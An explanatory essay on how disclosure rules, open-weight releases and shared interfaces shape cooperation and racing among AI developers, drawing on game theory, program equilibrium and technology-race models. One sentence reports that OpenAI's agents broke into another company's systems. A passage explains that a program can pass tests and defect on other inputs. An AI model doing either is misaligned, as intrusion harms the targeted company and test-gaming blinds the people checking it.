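# Disclosure rules, open release and cooperation among AI developers

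## What is disclosed, released or shared, and what counts as cooperation

Companies that develop advanced AI compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but each is affected by how the others behave. A serious accident at one firm can lead to regulation of all of them, and rivals can soon use one firm's published technique in their own models. Three instruments change how much each developer can learn or take from the others. A disclosure rule is a legal or contractual duty to reveal code, capabilities, safety practices or incidents to rivals, regulators or the public. An open-weight release publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that anyone can run and modify it. A shared interface is a common technical specification that lets one developer's products work with another's.

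Whether these instruments make rivals more cooperative depends on what passes from one developer to another and on the kind of cooperation in question.

### What each instrument gives away

| | What others obtain | Who obtains it | How soon | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Knowledge of practices, test results or incidents, sometimes code | Whoever the rule names | On the rule's timetable | The duty can end, but nobody unlearns what they have read |
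| Open-weight release | A working model | Anyone with a download link and enough hardware | The day the files go up | No, though later models can stay closed |
| Shared interface | The ability to connect products | Anyone who adopts the specification | As firms build support for it | Yes, at the price of breaking products that rely on it |

Open-weight release differs from other forms of release because it is permanent. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call it one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The developer also loses the ability to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a faulty version. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a real barrier only to casual users and does little to stop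 anyone who has already stored the files or uploaded them elsewhere.

A developer cannot recall models it has released, but it can change its policy on future ones. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes how OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open release with gpt-oss in 2025. A firm can therefore stop releasing models if its rivals use them and release nothing in return. RedMonk also finds that Chinese developers typically post weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more, if they release them at all.

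An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. Outside developers can write programs that use a model through its API without learning the model's weights. An API becomes a shared interface once competitors adopt the same specification, but they learn almost nothing from it about how capable or safe each other's models are. Shared interfaces will therefore probably affect joint technical work far more than mutual trust about safety.

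### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most developers release less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The definition also requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition because their licences restrict use and Meta released the code for running them but not the code for training them.

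The difference affects spillover, the progress that rivals gain from what one developer reveals or releases. A rival with only the weights can run the model, adapt it and build products on it, but has to work out how to produce the next one. With the data and training code, it can see how the model was made. The Initiative's definition also permits terms that require anyone who modifies a system to release the result on the same conditions. In software, a licence that imposes this duty on those who distribute modified versions is called copyleft, and it limits a rival's ability to use others' work without sharing its own changes.

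Legislators have not settled on one meaning of "open" AI. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation and disclosure duties but withdraws the exemption from products that earn money, whereas Singapore's framework expects developers to release everything needed to retrain the model from scratch. Under a rule like the EU's, releasing a model openly can reduce what its developer has to disclose.

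### Four things that go by the name of cooperation

Restraint is cooperation in which developers move more slowly or spend more on safety than each would choose alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes this kind of cooperation. It defines a cooperating company as one that maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Such companies can still compete fiercely over everything else.

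Rivals contribute when they put work into a common good such as shared code or a standard. Agreeing on a standard is slightly different, because firms may all want a common specification but disagree about whose to adopt. Collusion is cooperation among rivals at the expense of customers or the public. In any of these arrangements, a firm defects when it breaks the arrangement for private gain while others keep to it.

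An instrument that helps one form of cooperation can damage another, and open weights are the clearest case. They help contribution because developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices that originated around open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and open models also benefit from improvements made in closed ones. But releases such as DeepSeek's R1 also helped to narrow the gap between the best closed and the best open models, which the 2026 edition put at under a year. Askell and colleagues argue that close frontrunners make restraint harder, since a small lead (the capability gap between the most advanced developer and the next) is easy to lose and easy to overturn by cutting corners. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised much the same worry in his analysis of openness. Together, these claims establish only that the same release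 can increase contribution and reduce restraint. The size of the effect in practice is harder to determine.

Disclosure can also weaken competition, and much depends on who sees the information. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began collecting the actual invoice prices of ready-mixed concrete from 18 plants and publishing them by firm, usually about three months late. It hoped that builders would shop around. Until then suppliers had posted rigid list prices and given individual customers large confidential discounts. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the reported grades rose 15 to 20 per cent within a year, against general inflation of 1 to 2 per cent, and that rivals' prices in the same area converged. They explain that suppliers could now see when a competitor undercut them, which made secret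 discounting less worthwhile without any signed agreement.

The authority published its last figures in 1996. For a time it went on collecting prices from the two largest firms but did not publish them. The difference matters because a regulator can use information to inspect, fine or forbid, while rivals can use it to match, retaliate or copy. AI law provides for disclosure to both. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for instance, report serious incidents to an EU office. A rule that requires publication gives rivals the information too, whatever its purpose.

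Disclosure among rivals can do good as well as harm. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) explains that shared information can help firms to plan and buyers to choose, but can also raise prices. Concrete suppliers were able to stop undercutting each other on price because they could see what their rivals were doing, and AI developers would need the same visibility to stop undercutting each other on safety.

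That resemblance is now a legal problem. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could regard such a pact as competitors agreeing to restrict output. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that, within days of Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused the four companies of making such an agreement.

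Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that American enforcers mostly doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Existing guidance on cybersecurity favours the exchange of technical threat data, but it does not clearly cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the legal status of an agreed slowdown as an open question.

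Customers and bystanders gain from an agreed slowdown only if the danger is real and the slowdown reduces it; otherwise the delay harms them. A car industry case recounted in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* shows how easily useful cooperation can become collusion. Manufacturers worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

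### The games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe these situations in a common form. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back for safety or race. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and only their ranking matters for now.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

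This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it *dominates* holding back, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. It is the only one in this game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows for any payoffs in this order.

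Now swap the 3 and the 2, so that each developer would rather hold back provided the other does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this coordination game the Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. In one Nash equilibrium both players hold back, and in the other both race. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so A should hold back when *p* is above one half. If the payoff from holding back alone is −2 instead of 0, the threshold rises to three quarters.

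In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 2*p* for holding back and 2*p* + 1 for racing, so racing is better by 1 however trustworthy B is.

Credible information about a rival's intentions can lead to cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but not in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. It can also discourage cooperation in a Stag Hunt, because a developer that learns its rival has cut its safety team has good reason to race as well.

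It is debatable which game AI developers are in. Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that this may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choosing a common specification fits neither table. The essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes two friends who want to meet but prefer different pubs. Meeting at one pub gives them 20 and 10, meeting at the other gives them 10 and 20, and missing each other leaves each with 1 or 2. Neither gains by betraying the other, but they may still fail to meet, or hold out for their favourite pub. Two firms with rival interfaces may likewise fail to settle on one, or each hold out for its own.

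Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma because it makes punishment possible. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and from then on races forever. Let *d* be the chance that there is another round. Holding back throughout is worth 2/(1 − *d*), while racing now brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good as racing if *d* is at least one half. Cooperation is harder to sustain when there is a detection lag, the time between a developer changing course and its rivals finding out. If a developer can race and collect 3 for two rounds before anyone notices, *d* has to be at least about 0.71.

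The argument holds only if the players don't know which round is last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress could make development resemble a single round, which would weaken the threat of punishment just when the stakes were highest.

"Changing incentives" can therefore mean three things. A fine for skipping safety tests, or a customer who pays more for a safer product, changes the payoffs. A disclosure rule that lets rivals observe each other changes information, raising or lowering *p* and shortening the lag. The third option is to let a player commit to holding back if and only if the other does. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came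 close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI did. The value of such a promise depends on who can verify that the condition is met and enforce the promise.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical model can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions and which assumption is responsible for it, but not whether real firms meet those assumptions. Askell and colleagues say their model leaves out degrees of cooperation, unintentional defection by companies, and uncertainty about whether anyone has broken an agreement. Qiu and colleagues represent a developer's openness as a single number between 0 and 1 and call this an abstraction.

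Experiments use real players and can vary one thing at a time. Their limits have been clear since 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. The players did not defect in every round, as the equilibrium predicts. The mathematician John Nash replied that they could learn little from this about a single round, since a hundred linked rounds make a different game and people cannot reason backwards through all of them. Volunteers playing for small sums are in a situation even less like that of a company with billions at stake.

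Open-source software and shared interfaces have a history of decades, with real money at stake. But most of the firms involved chose to share, presumably because it suited them, so their success is weak evidence about firms that a law compels. Disclosure laws in other industries come closer to a test, because the rule comes from outside on a known date. Analysts still have to rule out other causes, as Albaek and colleagues did by checking building demand, spare capacity and the price of cement. A developer's effort on safety is also harder to measure than a price, which is a single number.

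The conduct of AI developers is the most relevant evidence and the hardest to interpret, because it covers only a handful of firms over a few years, with several things changing at once. For example, the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. A lawyer quoted by Clubic suggests that firms about to go public sometimes become cautious for their investors' sake.

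## Theory: players who can read each other's source code

A promise to hold back if and only if a rival does the same is worth little when nobody can check it. Suppose instead that each developer had to delegate its decision to a computer program, and that each program could read the other's code before acting. Cooperation can then be stable even if the players meet only once, have no reputation to protect and sign no contract. This is the purest case for mandatory disclosure because those other reasons to cooperate are absent.

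### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its version of a game, each player submits a program. A computer runs the programs, each of which can read the others' source code, and each program's output is its player's move. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

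In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, "cooperating" here means holding back and "defecting" means racing. One program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and trace it to 1980s papers by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. Here are its results against two simpler programs, with A's payoff first.

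| | B submits CliqueBot | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A always cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A always defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B submits CliqueBot, A gets 2 by submitting it too. Any other text makes B's program defect, and then A can get at most 1. A cannot get the payoff of 3 that makes racing attractive in the ordinary game, because it cannot change its move without changing its text. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game. A defector has no time to gain before anyone notices, and a known last round does not undermine cooperation, since cooperation can be sustained in a single round.

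Among these three programs, a player also risks nothing by choosing CliqueBot over constant defection, because CliqueBot's payoff is at least as high against each of them.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs defect against each other if one copy has a trivial change, such as an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Players who want to cooperate therefore have to agree in advance on every character. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to draw it up beforehand.

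It seems more natural for a program to run its opponent's code and see what it does. In the simplest version, two such programs never finish, because each keeps running the other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle and study sturdier programs that simulate their opponents and treat any two that act alike the same way.

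### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues used logic instead of comparing the programs' texts. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. This is possible because logicians can translate a statement about what a piece of code does into a statement about numbers. The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length. Critch worked out a version that could run on a real computer. It checks proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate.

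Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates. Against one that always defects, there is no proof to find, so it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only after finding a proof that the other will, which makes both searches seem bound to fail. Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent of whom expected defection after some five minutes of discussion.

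The two programs cooperate as long as *k* is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. This is odd because the premise seems safe to grant for any statement, yet a consistent system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

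Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a short enough proof of P. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on what the code contains, so the proof system can carry it out too. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. With a large enough limit, both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

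Step 3 depends entirely on Löb's theorem, and Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds in this case. They use a sentence S that reads "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate." Logic allows this kind of self-reference. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, and by combining this with S it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if S is provable, they cooperate, which is exactly what S states. This proves S, and since S is provable, the programs do cooperate. The proof doesn't require working through the endless chain in which A proves that B proves that A will cooperate.

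There is no equally good argument for mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. A proof that both players will defect would therefore not affect its move.

The same feature makes FairBot impossible to exploit. Whenever it cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. Two FairBots get 2 each. A player who switches to another program can get 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which cannot happen. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium, and a much more robust one than a pair of CliqueBots. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems. Critch extends the result to a wide class of programs that cooperate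 when they find a proof that the other cooperates.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against an unconditional cooperator to get 3. If developers behaved like this, a firm that published an unconditional promise to hold back would be giving its rivals a reason to race. Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs might nevertheless help cooperation across a population, since they could drive out the unconditional cooperators that constant defectors depend on.

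### When openness produces defection

Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse of FairBot, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It never exploits its opponent, by the same reasoning that protects FairBot from exploitation. Most people would guess that two CUPODs are more likely to cooperate with each other than two FairBots are.

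With a large enough search limit, two CUPODs defect against each other. Löb's theorem works in the other direction here: a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, so such a proof exists and the programs find it. With a very small limit they cooperate, because no proof fits within it. Being better able to read each other's code therefore lowers each program's payoff from 2 to 1. But a small limit is also risky. A CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects and gets 0, because even the obvious proof is longer than that.

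Critch and colleagues apply this to organisations. Two institutions may be getting along mainly because neither understands the other well, while both are ready to defect if they learn enough to expect defection. Once they reveal their inner workings, each can become confident that the other will defect, and so both defect. Critch and colleagues propose that an institution change its policy before it reveals its inner workings, from "cooperate unless we learn that they will defect" to "cooperate once we know that they will cooperate". If they are right, a disclosure law that takes effect before firms have made this change could do harm.

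Even specialists have trouble predicting these encounters. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, although they guessed that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved the guess right for a specific proof system, so CUPOD, which gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, gets 0. They also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The earlier paper gives as an easy exercise that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given enough search, it defects against everything. Proving the condition makes the program defect, so "I cooperate" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with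 a false premise counts as true. The proof therefore makes the condition true whatever the opponent does. These programs are only a few lines long, and managers trying to predict how rivals will respond to a published policy have a much harder problem.

Players can still cooperate when their behaviour is somewhat random. Critch and colleagues consider a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80 per cent when *q* is 0.9.

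### Seeing only part of the other's program

Rivals rarely see everything about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency, it assigns probability 1 to the actual program. With no transparency, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the players are playing the ordinary game.

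Between the extremes, much depends on whether players have what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. A player has these if, for any program it submits and any move, it could substitute a program that makes that move without changing the opponent's belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game (leaving aside players who choose their programs at random). For example, suppose both programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If player A switches to a program that defects but looks the same to player B, B's program receives the same input as before and still cooperates, so A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium.

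The theorem holds no matter what else the players learn about each other. A developer could publish thousands of pages about its models without making it easier for its rivals to cooperate, if it could have published the same pages while racing. Testing has the same problem. If B can only observe how A's program responds to a set of test inputs, A can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters defection only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real encounter.

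The theorem does not cover deviations that rivals detect only some of the time, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports at least as much cooperation. To examine particular cases, they computed the results for eight short programs, including FairBot (which they call DupocBot), CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 2 rather than 1.

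Under full transparency the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players always cooperate, both cooperate with probability 11/18, or both always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with a probability of at least one ninth. The researchers simulated which group a population would reach if programs met at random and those with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. The share fell to 97.5 per cent when they added two programs that cooperate with everything except one chosen target. Some pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what was assumed, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

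For partial transparency, they measured the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how probable it must be that the opponent is worth cooperating with before a program cooperates. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium when the information reflected how programs behave.

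| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. When the information reflected similarity between the programs' source code, a lower transparency was sometimes enough, such as 0.07 at a caution of 0.5. Programs that required certainty still needed full transparency.

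The figures are meaningful only within this library. The sharp thresholds result partly from the cut-off rule that each program follows, and the information in the model may be vague but nobody can falsify it. Outside the model, disclosure may still have no effect until there is enough of it, and cautious players may need far more of it than trusting ones.

### From programs to companies

A program that always defects ignores whatever it reads, so the best reply to it is to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Disclosure makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. The simulated populations did move towards cooperation, but their programs met repeatedly and the successful ones spread. A handful of AI developers making a few very large decisions do not go through this process. However, FairBot never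 gets the worst payoff, so a developer that could actually adopt a similar policy would need little trust in its rivals to do so.

A developer could adopt such a program only if rivals could read it. A large model's weights are an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them what the model will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks, and hope that research into the internal workings of models will help to close it. FairBot defects against code it cannot analyse, so by this logic a developer gains no trust by releasing something unreadable.

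A more basic mismatch with the theory is that weights describe a product, while directors and executives decide whether to race. A rival that downloads a model learns what its developer could build some months ago, but not whether the developer will delay its next model for safety tests. Software agents that negotiate on a company's behalf are closer to the players in the theory, and language models can already play games of this kind, but a board's decisions don't come from code that rivals could read.

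A company's closest equivalent to source code is its rules, staff and habits of decision. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel and then sign a "cooperative affidavit". The affidavit states that each will cooperate on learning that the other will, and that both will therefore cooperate. It is not a contract and adds no penalty. If it works, that is because both institutions already have rules like FairBot's and each has seen the other's. Critch and colleagues hope that a simpler proof of Löb's theorem will put the argument on firmer ground, but that proof was still a conjecture when they wrote. Even so, the idea suggests that a rule requiring developers to reveal their safety practices and the conditions under which they would stop training is closer to the theory than an open-weight release is.

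Companies also hold private information that their rules do not reveal, such as how capable an unreleased model is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the program game to players with private information. Their programs can make disclosure conditional on what the other program would do. Similarly, a developer might agree to reveal its test results only to rivals that reveal theirs.

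All of this assumes that the published code is the code in use. In Tennenholtz's game, the computer runs the same text that the other program has read, and Critch and colleagues assume that each institution sees the other's true operating procedures. A company can publish one safety policy and follow another, or follow the published one until doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If rivals can do this unseen, they have undetectable deviations, and by the theorem they are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A disclosure rule therefore needs inspectors who can compare what a developer publishes with what it does. The inspectors must also be quick, because a program responds before its opponent's move takes effect, whereas a company finds out some time afterwards.

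Even if all these conditions hold, the outcome may not be fair, or good for anyone outside the game. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. For example, the two programs could have B always cooperate and A cooperate half the time, with either program defecting if the other player submits a different text. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 1, which is what B would get from mutual defection. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium.

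The same mathematics applies if the players cooperate on charging a high price instead of holding back, though the customers who pay that price are not players. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional commitments, gives an example from retailing. When sellers in a concentrated market promise to match any competitor's price, the monopoly price becomes the best choice for all of them. A seller that cuts its price wins no customers, because the others' promises take effect at once. Denmark's concrete suppliers achieved something similar using invoice prices that were three months old. A disclosure rule for AI developers that covered prices or customer terms as well as safety practices would give them the means to cooperate on both.

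## Theory: races in which rivals know how capable the others are

A company that cannot read its rivals' decision rules can still learn how capable their AI models are from published test scores, downloaded weights or reports required by a disclosure rule. It can then judge how hard a rival would be to overtake. In some theoretical models of technology races, knowing rivals' capabilities makes competitors less careful.

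### A race between teams that see each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

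A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let *D* be the leader's margin over the runner-up, and suppose the leader has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D*, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of a working AI's value that a team loses if a rival builds it. The runner-up therefore leaves the leader alone if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

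The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. The runner-up would undercut any higher level, and the leader can win without going lower, which would only add to the risk of disaster. This matches the formula in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues.

With enmity *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.4), so it has nothing to gain. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.4. It would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing only 0.3. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. Full safety requires a lead of at least 0.5 when *e* = 0.5, but a lead of 0.2 is enough when *e* = 0.2.

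### What changes when teams know less

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to the maximum of 1. At *e* = 0.5, a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2, and one with capability 1.5 or more is fully safe. Weaker teams choose less safety because lower safety harms a team only if it wins, and they are unlikely to win.

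In the final case, no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning and chooses a safety level of µ/(2*e*), again up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

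| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but no law can restore it, because developers know roughly what their own models can do. A disclosure rule therefore moves them from the fourth column to the fifth. Whether that lowers the risk depends on µ and *e*. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. At *e* = 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk if µ is below about 1.7 and raises it if µ is higher. At *e* = 1, it never lowers the risk.

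The last two columns differ because the danger comes from different situations. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless when its capability is low, which means that every team was weak. If they know everyone's, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close, however capable both are. As µ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Raising µ from 2 to 4 at *e* = 0.5 cuts the risk from 19 to 5 per cent when capabilities are private, but only from 23 to 12 per cent when they are public.

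Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

In this model, though, narrowing the differences in capability between teams raises the risk more than revealing them does. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk from 19 to 23 per cent. If shared technology then halved the spread of capabilities, so that µ fell to 1, the risk would rise to 42 per cent. If the technology also allowed three more teams to join the race, the risk would rise to 67 per cent. An open-weight release can reveal capabilities, narrow the differences and bring in new teams all at once, whereas a duty to publish test results mainly reveals capabilities.

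These percentages follow exactly from assumptions that nobody has measured: that a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety, that teams choose once and can't reconsider, and that the team with the higher score always wins.

### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the last of these assumptions. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. The state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a gap of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

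If *m* is close to 0, the race is nearly a coin toss, so neither state gains by cutting corners and both are fully safe. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. Between these extremes, public knowledge of capabilities switches from safer than private knowledge to more dangerous. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Even above that point, the added danger may be small. With the same values and a race that the higher score always wins, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

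Disclosure lowers the risk when states learn that they are far apart in capability and raises it when they learn that they are close. How decisive a lead is matters mostly in close races. Two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities will give up a lot of safety for a slight edge, but only if a slight edge wins, and both quickly become more careful once luck can overturn it. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners whoever their rival is, and luck does less to change their behaviour.

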